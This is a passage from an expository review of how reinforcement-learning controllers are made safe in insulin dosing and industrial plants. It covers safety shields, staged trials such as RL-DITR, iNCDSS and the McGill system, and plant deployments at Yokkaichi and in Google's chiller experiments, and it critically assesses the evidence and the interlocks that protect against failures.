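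Recording the dose actually given avoids that false lesson, but the learner has no evidence about the 3 units. Its estimate for them comes from extrapolation, as in offline learning, and may stay too high indefinitely. Recording the given dose also causes a problem for algorithms whose updates assume that the policy itself chose it.

Designers can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the shield blocks a proposed dose. The learner then learns to avoid harmful doses without the patient receiving them, but it also learns to avoid good doses that the shield blocks by mistake.

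*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* trains the policy to imitate the corrected dose a*. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is:

loss = −log π(a* | s)

If the policy gives the corrected dose a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.3, and at 90% it is about 0.1. In simulation, training with this loss made the policy learn faster than without the planner, and the policy no longer had to discover by trial which doses to avoid. But the policy copies the planner's mistakes. If the 30-minute forecast misses a low that arrives after two hours, training will reinforce the dose that causes it.

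The forecast model has a similar problem. If it wrongly predicts that 3 units will cause low blood sugar, the shield always blocks that dose, so the model never gets the data it needs to correct the prediction. This is safe but can leave the patient underdosed. Designers can relax the limit in small steps, as in the methods that widen a certified set.

Kwon and colleagues avoided these problems by training without the shield and adding it only to fixed policies, so their results don't show what happens when a policy learns with a shield in place. Their shield changed about 28% of PPO-Lag's decisions, or roughly 80 a day, so the doses patients received depended on both the policy and the shield. A release test should therefore cover the two together, and should be repeated after any change to the threshold, the penalty or the forecast model.

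## What has been tried on patients

Researchers have tested shields, release tests and certified steps almost entirely on simulated patients. Trials of "artificial intelligence" on real patients are easy to mistake for evidence about reinforcement learning. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomised trials and describes none of the systems as reinforcement learning. One system follows dosing rules that clinicians approved in advance, and two are neural networks that copy a conventional controller.

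RL-DITR uses reinforcement learning, and its developers documented each step from hospital records to a first trial. This makes it a good example of staged entry, where a system gains influence over treatment only after passing a less risky test.

### Training RL-DITR

Wang and colleagues built and checked the system with records of 12,981 people with type 2 diabetes, covering 119,941 days of treatment in Shanghai hospitals. The patients injected their insulin, ate standard hospital meals and had no acute illness or surgery. The team left out anyone who used an insulin pump or took glucocorticoids, steroid drugs that raise glucose. The records therefore include little of the acute illness and irregular eating that make dosing hard elsewhere.

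The team first trained a patient model, a neural network that takes a patient's history and a proposed dose and predicts what happens next. The model forecasts the seven periods of the next day one at a time, using each prediction as input for the next. Its glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L (38 mg/dL) in the internal test set and 2.28 mmol/L (41 mg/dL) in the external one. With an error of 38 mg/dL, a forecast of 108 mg/dL could mean a true reading of 70 or 146 mg/dL. A reinforcement learner can use such a model to learn which doses tend to work, but the model is too inaccurate to screen single doses as a shield does.

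The policy then trained on both the records and the patient model, by reducing this loss:

loss = loss on recorded treatment + ε₁ × loss on simulated treatment + ε₂ × gap from the clinician's dose

The first two terms make the policy favour doses that led to high rewards in the records or in the model. The third penalises departures from clinicians' doses but does not prevent them. The policy could recommend up to 40 units at a time, and any firm limit had to come from the physicians.

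The system recommends a day's treatment by building sequences of doses one period at a time. At each step, it keeps the ten sequences with the highest predicted reward, and at the end it proposes the best one.

### Three reviews and a trial

The same system then went through four stages, in which its advice came gradually closer to patients.

| Stage | Cases | Who received the recommended doses | Result |
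|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with 15 physicians | 40 patients, 226 doses | Nobody | Average error of 1.18 units |
| Comparison at an outside hospital | 40 cases | Nobody | Experts preferred the system's plan 64% of the time |
| Bedside review | 20 patients, 40 plans | Patients whose endocrinologist agreed | Endocrinologists adopted 77.5% at the second review |
| Feasibility trial | 16 patients | Patients, unless a physician objected | Physicians adopted 90.2% |

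The team compared the system with physicians on cases more recent than its training records. Three specialists set reference doses in a blinded review. The system came closer to those doses than physicians with one to three years' experience (1.46 units away) or four to seven years' (1.27), but not as close as the most senior group (0.95).

In 42 of the 226 cases, though, the system either changed the dose in a different direction from the specialists or differed from them by more than 20%. Any dangerous recommendation was probably among those 42.

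At the outside hospital, experts compared the system's plans with those the treating physicians had used, without knowing which was which. They repeated the exercise at least two weeks later and again preferred the system's plan about two-thirds of the time. That makes a careless or random preference unlikely, but the experts judged the plans only on paper.

Three endocrinologists at the bedside found about 70% of the plans acceptable at first. They adopted many more at the second review, after working with the system daily for at least two weeks. Wang and colleagues report no change to the system between the reviews and interpret the increase as growing trust. The adoption rate therefore depends on the physicians' trust as well as the quality of the advice. More trust is useful if the advice is good, but it also makes the physicians' review a weaker check on bad advice.

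### Sixteen patients, up to five days

The feasibility trial ran from June to October 2022. A physician confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject any of them. Seven fingerprick readings a day guided the treatment. Patients also wore continuous glucose monitors, but the team used these only to measure results and left the alarms off. Meals were standard, and other diabetes drugs stayed the same.

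Mean glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L (200 mg/dL) in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L (155 mg/dL) in the last 24. Time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, and time above 250 mg/dL fell from 10.6% to 0.9%. Time below 70 mg/dL was nearly unchanged, going from 1.2% to 1.3%. No patient had a severe low, defined in the trial as a reading under 40 mg/dL or an episode that required another person's help.

The fall in glucose without more lows is encouraging, but the trial had no control group, and the team's own estimate suggests that ordinary care would have done about as well. The team made this estimate to decide how many patients to enrol, using published studies and its own earlier inpatients. It expected mean glucose to fall by 2.5 mmol/L from a starting level of 11 when clinicians adjusted insulin without the system. With RL-DITR, mean glucose fell by 2.5 mmol/L from 11.1.

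The safety result is weak because the trial was small and short. By the formula for event-free weeks, applied to patients instead of weeks, zero severe events in 16 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 17% per patient. Sixteen patients over five days also provide at most 80 patient-days of data, or about 11 patient-weeks, while ruling out a weekly rate of 1% takes 299 event-free patient-weeks.

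The physicians rejected nearly one in ten of the policy's recommendations, so the trial's results reflect the policy and the physicians together. If any of the rejected doses were dangerous, the policy alone might have harmed a patient.

Wang and colleagues report no retraining during the trial, so the policy appears to have been fixed. The training records end in April 2021 and the trial ended in October 2022, so one version took about 18 months to go through all the stages. A system that learned from live patients and repeated every stage for each new version could change its policy only about once every 18 months. Later versions would not need to be connected to the hospital's records again, but they would still need the reviews and the trial.

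### A similar system against senior physicians

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), a related group of researchers, tested iNCDSS in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*. Like RL-DITR, iNCDSS recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, but its trial had a control group, which RL-DITR lacked.

The iNCDSS trial does not appear to be a follow-up to RL-DITR's, although the two papers share six authors and both systems ran at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai. Ying and colleagues trace iNCDSS to a different study from 2023 and mention neither RL-DITR nor reinforcement learning. They also began screening patients in October 2021, a month before the hospital connected RL-DITR and almost nine months before RL-DITR's own trial. The two systems may share data or methods, but unless that is confirmed, the iNCDSS results can't count as evidence for reinforcement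 learning.

The team randomly assigned 149 patients at three hospitals to five days of dosing by iNCDSS or by physicians with more than ten years' experience in endocrinology. Each day the system proposed doses for the next 24 hours, and physicians reviewed them on their morning round.

Patients in the iNCDSS group spent 76.4% of the time in range, compared with 73.6% in the physician group. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better. Before the trial, the team had decided to call the system "noninferior" if it was at most 6 points worse, or about 86 minutes a day. Even the low end of the interval meets that standard, but the result doesn't show that iNCDSS is better than a senior physician.

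Time between 54 and 70 mg/dL was also similar, at 3.3% with iNCDSS and 3.1% with physicians. The iNCDSS group received less insulin, but the difference disappeared once the team accounted for the doses patients were taking at the start. No patient in either group had a reading below 40 mg/dL. With 75 people in the iNCDSS group, the upper bound on the risk of such a reading is 3.9% per patient over the five days.

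Physicians adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations, so this trial measures the effect of the system's own advice much more closely than RL-DITR's trial did. The eight rejections could still have prevented a serious mistake. Ying and colleagues describe no retraining, so this policy also appears to have been fixed.

The physician group's results also help in interpreting RL-DITR's. Patients in the physician group were admitted to hospital because their diabetes was poorly controlled. With standard meals and daily attention from a specialist, but no algorithm, their blood glucose was in the target range almost three-quarters of the time.

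### Settings that change with the patient

Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, tested a system from McGill University that did learn from each patient during treatment. It adjusts the daily background dose and the mealtime settings of people with type 1 diabetes who inject their insulin. Once a week, the algorithm:

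1. takes the last seven days of glucose readings, doses and meals;
2. fits a model of that person's response to insulin, starting from the settings that earlier weeks had led to;
3. works out which settings would have given the best control that week;
4. blends those with the current settings, giving the new ones more weight when the model fits well and the estimate is more certain.

If a patient takes 20 units a day and the model suggests 24, weighting the two equally gives 22 units a day for the next week. Another rule makes the recommendation less aggressive when the patient's glucose has tended to run low after meals.

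This is a narrow form of live learning because only a few numbers change for each person and the method for updating them stays fixed. The study does not call it reinforcement learning.

The trial randomly assigned 84 adults to this system or to an ordinary dose calculator for 12 weeks. Its main measure was HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached, which reflects average blood glucose over the past two to three months. HbA1c fell from 8.6% to 8.1% with the learning system and from 8.6% to 8.5% with the calculator. After adjustment for starting levels, the difference was 0.40 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.75. In a later, unplanned analysis, HbA1c worsened by at least half a point in 2% of the learning-system group and 21% of the calculator group.

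The average insulin dose did not differ between the groups, because the algorithm raised some people's doses and lowered others'. By the final week, 12 of the 42 people in the learning group had higher background and mealtime settings than at the start, 11 had lower ones, and the rest had a mixture.

The sensor readings are harder to reconcile with the improvement, because they show no difference between the groups in time spent in, above or below the target range. Kobayati and colleagues suggest that the trial was too small to detect a difference, given how much glucose varies in people who inject insulin, and that their early-model sensors were inaccurate. The readings also cover all 12 weeks, including the first few, when doses had hardly changed. Both groups spent more than the recommended 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL, though the sensors may have overstated this time.

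Participants could override any recommendation, and they overrode 41 of the 504. A clinician also had to approve any setting that had moved more than 30% from its starting value or from the last approved value. Clinicians reviewed 50 such changes and approved all of them without modification. Because each approval resets the starting point, large changes can still build up. A dose of 20 units could rise to 26 without approval and then, after one approval, to almost 34 before needing another.

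Nobody in the learning group had a severe low in 504 patient-weeks. If the weeks were independent, the upper bound on the weekly rate would be 0.6%. With a correlation of 0.2 between weeks from the same person, it would be 1.9%. Even with that correlation, the study provides far more evidence than RL-DITR's 11 weeks. The learning group reported more adverse events (22, compared with 4), but 12 of the 22 were respiratory infections, and the investigators judged none of the serious events related to the study.

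The trial's design also avoids the 18-month wait for each version, because Kobayati and colleagues tested the updating procedure, with its weekly interval, blending rule and 30% threshold, instead of running a separate trial for each new set of doses. The result covers the many settings that the procedure produced, but it stops applying if the procedure changes. A learner with more freedom would need a much larger trial, because it could produce a wider range of policies and a harmful one might not appear in a small sample.

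Earlier systems that adapted to each patient did not improve glucose control. Rodrigues and colleagues describe two, ABC4D and PEPPER, which recommend mealtime doses using stored records of earlier meals. In the ABC4D trial, participants accepted 78.7% of the adaptive system's meal doses, compared with 93.5% of an ordinary calculator's, and they tended to take less than the adaptive system recommended. Time in range did not improve. Letting patients overrule a system protects them from bad doses, but they can also lose the benefit of good ones. With PEPPER, time in range was 62.5%, compared with 58.4% for a standard calculator, a difference that could be due to chance. That trial ended early because a device it relied on was discontinued. PEPPER also required people to revise the stored cases by hand.

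### The Virginia trial

Among the trials with a comparison group, a small one from Virginia showed the largest gain in time in range. According to the University of Virginia's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026), 30 people with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin for 16 weeks. One group followed weekly advice from an algorithm that analysed the previous two weeks of sensor data, and its time in range rose from 54.1% to 75.3%. The other group adjusted doses using fingerprick readings, and its time in range rose only from 50.2% to 55.3%.

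Veeva's registry listing, *the effect and safety of a novel cgm based titration algorithm*, shows that the trial assigned participants to the algorithm and the comparison group in a 2:1 ratio, which means about 20 and 10 people. With about ten people in the comparison group, one or two unusual patients could shift its average by several points. The trial's consent form, the University of Virginia's *An Exploratory 16-Week Pilot Study* (2024), describes it as a pilot funded by Novo Nordisk, which makes degludec, the insulin the participants took.

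A bigger problem is that one group had both the algorithm and the sensor data, while the other had neither. The trial therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the algorithm and how much a clinician could have achieved with the same readings. A fairer test would give both groups sensor-based advice, from the algorithm in one group and from a person in the other.

The university does not describe the algorithm as reinforcement learning. Participants adjusted their own doses, which could change weekly, but the announcement mentions no change to the algorithm. It also gives no figures for low glucose, which are essential for judging a treatment that raises time in range by 21 points.

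### Systems that dose without asking

In all of these trials, a person had to act on the advice before the patient received a dose. Rodrigues and colleagues also describe systems that control a pump directly. The best known is the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas, which Boris Kovatchev's group at the University of Virginia tested in 2024.

Its network learned to imitate a conventional controller that plans ahead with a model of the patient. It was trained on about 4.5 million simulated days of that controller's decisions. This is supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. The network did not change during the trial.

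Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes spent two 20-hour sessions in a hotel, one with the network and one with the original controller. Time in range was 86.1% with the network and 87.3% with the original controller, and time below 70 mg/dL was 1.9% with the network and 1.8% with the original. When both ran on the same data, their doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. The network used about a sixth of the original's computing time.

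The trial shows that a neural network can reproduce an accepted controller closely enough to dose people for most of a day. It doesn't show whether a network can find a better policy, because a network that copies the controller more closely has less room to improve on it. Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, similarly conclude that machine learning may at first make proven controllers more efficient instead of replacing them. Such a copy could serve as the baseline policy for live learning.

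A later pilot used a smaller network, which needed 11 kilobytes of storage instead of about 3,500. Six adults used it at home for a week while researchers monitored them remotely. On days when they announced no meals, their glucose was in range 67.7% of the time. The small network's doses closely matched the original's, and a check of past data found no deviations when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, where an extra dose would do the most harm.

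Another reviewed trial, somewhat relevant to shields, compared two automatic systems that adjust insulin for exercise in 25 adults. Both used a neural network to predict low glucose and stop the pump in advance. Time below 70 mg/dL during a 12-hour clinic session was 1.3% with one system and 2.5% with the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Because both groups had this protective layer, the trial can't show whether the layer prevented any lows. Testing that would require a group with the layer switched off, which is hard to justify if the researchers believe it works.

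One automatic system that did use reinforcement learning delivered anaesthesia. Moore and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, trained a controller in simulation and then used it to give the anaesthetic propofol to human volunteers. The controller adjusted the infusion according to the bispectral index, a number computed from brain waves that indicates how deeply someone is sedated. Control was accurate and stable compared with published results for other systems, but the study had no comparison group.

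Propofol is easier to control than insulin in one respect, because its effect appears within minutes. Volunteers are also easier to treat than surgical patients, whose need for anaesthetic changes with pain and blood loss.

### Why some trials found a benefit

The systems differ most in what changed during treatment and in who could stop a dose.

| System | Method | What changed during use | Who could overrule it |
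|---|---|---|---|
| RL-DITR | Reinforcement learning | The doses, under a fixed policy | A physician, twice a day |
| iNCDSS | Machine learning, type not stated | The doses, with no retraining reported | A physician, every morning |
| McGill system | Bayesian model | Each person's dose settings, weekly | The participant, and a clinician for large changes |
| Virginia algorithm | Algorithm using two weeks of sensor data | Each person's dose, weekly | The participants, who adjusted their own insulin |
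| Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas | Network that copies a controller | The doses, under a fixed policy | Nobody approved individual doses |

None of these trials let a reinforcement learning policy keep learning from the patients it was dosing. Trials of health apps have allowed such learning, but their policies chose messages rather than drugs.

More sophisticated methods also have not consistently produced larger benefits. One of the clearest improvements in the review came from a voice assistant that applied fixed, clinician-approved rules to 39 adults with type 2 diabetes. Over eight weeks, 81% of its users reached their glucose target, compared with 25% of people under standard care. The assistant changed doses an average of 7.3 times per person, versus 1.6 times under standard care.

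More frequent adjustment could explain much of the pattern across the other trials too. iNCDSS was tested against specialists who reviewed doses every day, and the results were nearly equal. The McGill system issued 504 weekly recommendations, while the control group and its doctors made only 65 changes in the same 12 weeks. To show that learning itself helps, a trial would have to give the comparison group a simple fixed rule that adjusts doses just as often.

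Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that these systems appear safe in the short term, and no trial in their review reported severe hypoglycaemia caused by the advice. They rate only the iNCDSS trial as having a low risk of bias. Their review leaves out the McGill and Virginia trials, which both favoured the algorithm, so it may slightly understate the evidence of benefit.

The seven reviewed trials enrolled 321 people, but pooling them would not give a meaningful rate of severe events because they tested different kinds of systems. A week of safe use of a voice assistant is not evidence that a neural network controlling a pump is safe, and results from neither system show whether a policy that changes as it learns is safe. Among these trials, the only direct evidence on insulin dosing by reinforcement learning comes from RL-DITR's 16 patients, whose physicians could reject any dose.

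## What has been tried on industrial plants

Industry has gone further than medicine in letting a policy trained by reinforcement learning act without approval. At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, such a policy has set two valves on a distillation column for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The article covers a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, an engineer at the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, which supplied the control system and the learning algorithm, sponsored the coverage. The figures on this column come from the vendor and its customer, so they call for more caution than results from an independent trial.

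### The Yokkaichi distillation column

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. This one purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. The liquid in the column has to stay near a set level, because fluctuations can spoil the product. Waste heat and steam both heat the column, so using more waste heat saves steam. Rain or snow can upset the balance by suddenly changing the outside temperature.

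Conventional controllers already ran most of the process. The most common type, PID control, moves a valve based on how far a reading is from its target, how long the gap has lasted and how fast the gap is changing. Plant staff had tried and failed to automate the two valves with conventional methods, so operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes.

In August 2020 Yokogawa began a joint project with the plant, which then belonged to the chemical company JSR. Control Global and Yokogawa (2022) describe how the policy reached the valves:

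1. **Simulator.** Yokogawa built a model of the plant, and the algorithm learned a policy on it.
2. **Engineers' review.** The team compared the policy's choices with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. If they couldn't explain its behaviour, or its energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.
3. **Manual entry.** For six months the policy proposed valve settings from live readings, and operators typed in the ones they accepted.
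4. **Direct control.** The policy moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the policy at any time.

The manual stage has the same weakness as the physicians' review of RL-DITR. Operators entered only the settings they accepted, so the column seldom reached the situations that rejected settings would have caused. Direct control would have been the policy's first live test in those situations.

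Direct control ran for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators never had to take over, and all the product met its specification. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't considered. Operators will find it hard to decide when to step in if they can't tell whether an unfamiliar move is an improvement or a fault.

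By the formula for event-free weeks, five weeks without a takeover are too few to rule out a weekly takeover rate as high as 45%. Sakura says the system has since run for more than four years without problems related to the model. If that means about 208 independent weeks under one policy, the upper bound falls to 1.4%. But weeks at one plant resemble each other, and ENEOS decides which problems count as related to the model.

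The policy may also have changed. The case study says that Yokogawa modified it using data on how the first version behaved, and that the new, more stable version went into use in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023), which announced the plant's formal adoption of the system, says that the same model could remain in use after the shutdown even though engineers had modified the plant, and presents this as proof of robustness. Neither document explains the discrepancy. If the case study is right, the year of operation that followed provides little evidence of how well the first version would have controlled the modified plant.

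The March 2023 adoption announcement reports 40% less steam use than under manual control. A footnote limits this figure to the steam previously used to hold the liquid level. If that were a quarter of all the steam the column used, the total would have fallen by only 10%. A Yokogawa consultant says in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) that the customer calculated the saving itself. ENEOS pays for the steam, so it has a reason to count it carefully, but the announcement doesn't include the readings an outsider would need to repeat the calculation or explain how the comparison allowed for weather or production rate.

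The 40% also comes from a comparison with people adjusting valves by hand. Sakura says ENEOS chose this column because conventional control had not solved the problem, and that it doesn't want to replace conventional controllers where they work well. That figure therefore doesn't show how much a learned policy would save on a column that already has a good automatic controller.

The policy learned by trial and error in the simulator and appears to have stayed fixed while it controlled the valves. The reported revision in April 2022 was a mild form of live learning because it used data from the same column, but engineers made the change while the policy was out of use. When staff later worked on another model, they planned to return to the current one if the new one failed. The current model operates within 5% of the target level, and the goal is to get within 2%.

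The technique has also become an off-the-shelf product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces that CENTUM, the company's main plant control system, includes AI functions as standard from 19 November 2026. More plants will be able to install such a policy easily, but each will still need its own simulator, review and trial period.

### An algorithm that needs few trials

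Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in Japan developed the algorithm, called factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP). Researchers at the institute had used an earlier version to train robots. The name refers to the methods the algorithm uses to learn from less data.

*Dynamic policy programming* gives every action a preference, Ψ, and chooses actions with higher preferences more often. *Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010) sets out the update from sampled data. With a discount factor γ, it is:

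new Ψ(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) + r + γ × Ψ̄(s′) − Ψ̄(s)

Here r is the reward for action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and Ψ̄ is the average preference in a state under the current policy. Suppose a learner can open the waste-heat valve slightly or leave it alone. Both actions lead to the same next state, opening the valve earns a reward of 1, and leaving it alone earns 0. Each update then widens the gap between the two preferences by 1. If the probability of an action is proportional to e^Ψ, the chance of opening the valve rises from 50% to 73%, then 88%, then 95%.

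A method that always took the action with the highest estimate would raise the chance of opening the valve from 50% to 100% after the first update. Changing the chance gradually makes one misleading result less harmful. If opening the valve happened to score 0.5 worse than leaving it alone in the second update, the chance of opening it would drop from 73% to 62%, and later data could restore it.

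The *kernel* part estimates the preference in a new situation from similar ones, so experience at a liquid level of 51% also informs the choice at 52%. The *factorial* part splits a large decision into smaller ones. Ten valves with five possible moves each have almost 9.8 million combinations, but a learner that treats the valves separately has only 50 moves to assess. However, it can miss effects that depend on several valves moving together.

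*Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) tested a close relative of FKDPP on a commercial simulator of a whole chemical plant. Without being given a model of the process, the algorithm learned a stable policy that performed about as well as an advanced model-based controller.

Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of FKDPP's inventors, says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that FKDPP needs only about 30 learning trials. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute says in Yokogawa (2023) that this low number made a commercial product feasible. Engineers must retrain whenever they correct the plant model, change the reward or add a limit. If one trial took an hour to simulate, 30 would take just over a day, while the 300 rounds that Fox and colleagues needed for each simulated patient would take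 nearly two weeks.

Thirty trials are still too many for a live column if the early ones produce bad product or trip an interlock. In the later *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, Zhu, Takami and colleagues (2022) claim that the policy improves steadily from version to version even with poorly chosen settings. That would help when learning on a live plant, but a policy can improve and still exceed its limits, and their experiments also used a simulated plant.

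### Cooling systems that learned in use

A chiller plant, which makes cold water for air conditioning, has allowed much more freedom. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live experiments by Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-services company Trane. The two sites were a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

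The BCOOLER system learned on the plants it controlled. It retrained every day on all the data collected so far, and 5% of its decisions were deliberate exploration. It made a decision every five minutes, so about 14 decisions a day were exploratory.

Each decision covered 12 settings, such as water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers. The reward was the negative of the energy used. BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed 59 fixed rules. Ten neural networks, trained on the same data from different starting points, then predicted energy use and 24 limited readings over the next 15 minutes. A combination stayed on the list only if every reading passed this check (with the signs reversed for a lower limit):

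average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit

For example, if cold water must not exceed 45°F (7.2°C), the networks' average prediction might be 44.6. If their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3, adding it gives 44.9 and the combination passes. If the standard deviation is 0.6, the total is 45.2 and the combination fails. This check is a shield in the earlier sense, and it also applied during exploration. Among the combinations that passed, BCOOLER usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty for uncertainty. When it explored, it favoured uncertainty instead.

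If no combination remained, or if a reading broke its limit by more than the tolerated amount, Trane's conventional controller took over automatically. A person then had to flip a switch before BCOOLER could resume.

The comparison was much better than the one at Yokkaichi. Each experiment lasted three months, and control alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's controller. The team discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building. Engineers had tuned Trane's controller before the experiments, so the savings over an average chiller plant might be larger.

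The saving grew over time. Learning may have contributed, but so may the software fixes the team made during the test and the cooler weather, which gives the plant more room to save. Luo and colleagues couldn't separate these causes because comparing two versions of the policy fairly would have taken too long. The experiments show that a policy can keep learning on a working plant and save energy, but not how much of the saving came from the learning.

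BCOOLER also stayed within its limits only most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. Luo and colleagues write that a small amount of violation was acceptable. In a shopping centre, for example, a few minutes of slightly warm water may go unnoticed. This tolerance is a large part of why live learning was possible.

### What Luo and colleagues found hard

The BCOOLER team had no accurate simulator, and the records from the conventional controller were surprisingly unhelpful. That controller followed fixed rules and rarely varied its settings, so a network could predict energy use from the weather and demand without using the settings. The water-plant records in the earlier example had the same problem. The team eventually trained only on BCOOLER's own data, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

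Ordinary prediction error didn't reveal the fault. The engineers wrote tests based on a few dozen relationships they knew to be true, for instance that two chillers use more energy than one when demand is low. They combined the results into a single score and relied mainly on it when deciding whether to use a new model. They sometimes accepted a larger overall prediction error in exchange for a network that responded correctly to its settings.

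Writing down the limits was difficult too. Facility managers can easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to list every limit in advance. Some limits conflicted and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others forbade settings that the conventional controller used routinely, so the team relaxed those limits with Trane's help. On a more hazardous plant, relaxing a limit because it blocks the learner would need much more scrutiny.

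The equipment also changed, as mineral scale and dirt slowly made the chillers less efficient and cleaning suddenly restored them. Temperature sensors drifted, and at times a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave 45°F water in the pipe, exactly at the limit. That saved energy, but if a technician had corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have produced 47°F water until BCOOLER adapted.

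Finally, turning a chiller on or off has consequences for hours. To prevent wear, one rule stopped chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team therefore used hand-written rules, not the learner, to decide when to switch chillers. A 30-minute glucose forecast is also too short to cover the full effect of a dose.

### Later deployments and chemical dosing

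Evidence from cooling is still limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two field experiments and no broad, lasting rollout. The survey doesn't count Google's earlier work on data-centre cooling because it requires a public primary source showing that the controller used reinforcement learning. However, Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to the one in those data centres.

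appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* describes a plant controller and claims that engineers regularly retrain its model. It reports a 60% reduction in a measure of control error and a drop in manual control from 20 days to less than one. The description is promotional and doesn't name the plant, so it adds little to the evidence on live learning.

FKDPP is now used on larger processes. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several cooperating policies control the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Such a unit washes acid gases out of natural gas with a solution of amine, a chemical that binds them, and heats the solution with steam so that it can be reused. This is closer to drug dosing than holding a liquid level is, because too little amine leaves acid gas in the product and too much wastes steam.

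Yokogawa trained the policies on a simulator and introduced them in three phases, section by section. In initial results, the plant used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, with fewer manual interventions. The companies were still evaluating the system when they announced these figures. The announcement doesn't specify what period they cover, or whether "usage" of amine means the amount circulating or the amount replaced. Nothing in it suggests that the policies learn while in use. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* repeats the savings and adds that the plant's interlocks remained intact.

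Water treatment is a closer match to insulin dosing, because operators add a chemical to suit an inflow they don't control. At the drinking-water plant that Janjua and colleagues studied, the learning system only predicted sensor readings. Testing a policy that set the dose there would take far longer than the test at Yokkaichi. One valve adjustment every 15 minutes adds up to 3,360 in 35 days. Operators at the water plant change the chemical rate no more than once a day, so 3,360 changes would take more than nine years.

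One advantage of the slow pace is that an operator can easily review one dose a day. A water plant could therefore keep a learned policy at the manual-entry stage permanently and lose very little. The operator would still need information about filter wear, because a dose that looks sensible today may be one of a long series of doses that are each slightly too large.

### What protects a plant

Plants have several protections that don't depend on the policy. Interlocks act whichever controller is running the plant, and some prevent equipment from starting until certain conditions are met. At Yokkaichi, the control system also works with emergency shutdown devices and fire protection.

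Operators can usually take over as well, because they ran the process before the policy did. That ability may fade if the policy runs for years and new staff never learn to adjust the valves by hand. Spare equipment provides another safety margin. Large chiller plants often have several chillers, towers and pumps, partly so that one can fail without stopping the cooling.

Many plants can also shut down in an orderly way, whereas a person with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin. A shutdown interrupts production, and restarting may be risky in itself, but a column can stay off until it is repaired.

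### What these protections miss

Interlocks are designed to detect immediate danger, such as excess pressure, and may never react to poor product quality. A distillation column can run at a safe pressure and temperature while its butadiene falls below the required purity. If the laboratory tests samples every eight hours, a bad policy could fill a tank with unusable product before anyone knows.

Interlocks can miss wear too, as with the water plant's filter. A policy that constantly moves a valve to hold the liquid level steady may wear out the valve. The published results from Yokkaichi cover steam, level and quality, but not the number of valve movements. Sensor drift is even harder to catch, because the policy and the operators may rely on the same wrong reading. An interlock with its own sensor helps only if that sensor hasn't drifted too.

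Engineers usually designed the interlocks for a controller other than the learned policy. Suppose a vessel has a pressure alarm at 8 bar and a trip at 10 bar. Under manual control the pressure never rises by more than 0.1 bar a minute, so an operator has at least 20 minutes to respond to the alarm before the trip. If a learned policy can move two valves together and raise the pressure by 1 bar a minute, the operator may have only two minutes.

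How often the plant relies on an interlock matters as much. Suppose an interlock fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the old controller needs it once in ten years, the expected time between failures is about 1,000 years. A policy that saves energy by running close to the limit might need it once a month, which shortens that time to about eight years. Each successful trip would seem to show that the protection works, even though such frequent trips make an accident far more likely. Engineers should therefore treat any increase in trips or alarms as a fault in the policy, even if nothing was damaged.

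### Patient and plant compared

| Point | Patient on insulin | Industrial plant |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing a bad action | Nobody can remove the insulin; food or glucagon can counter it | Operators can often reverse a valve, but not an explosion or a spoiled batch |
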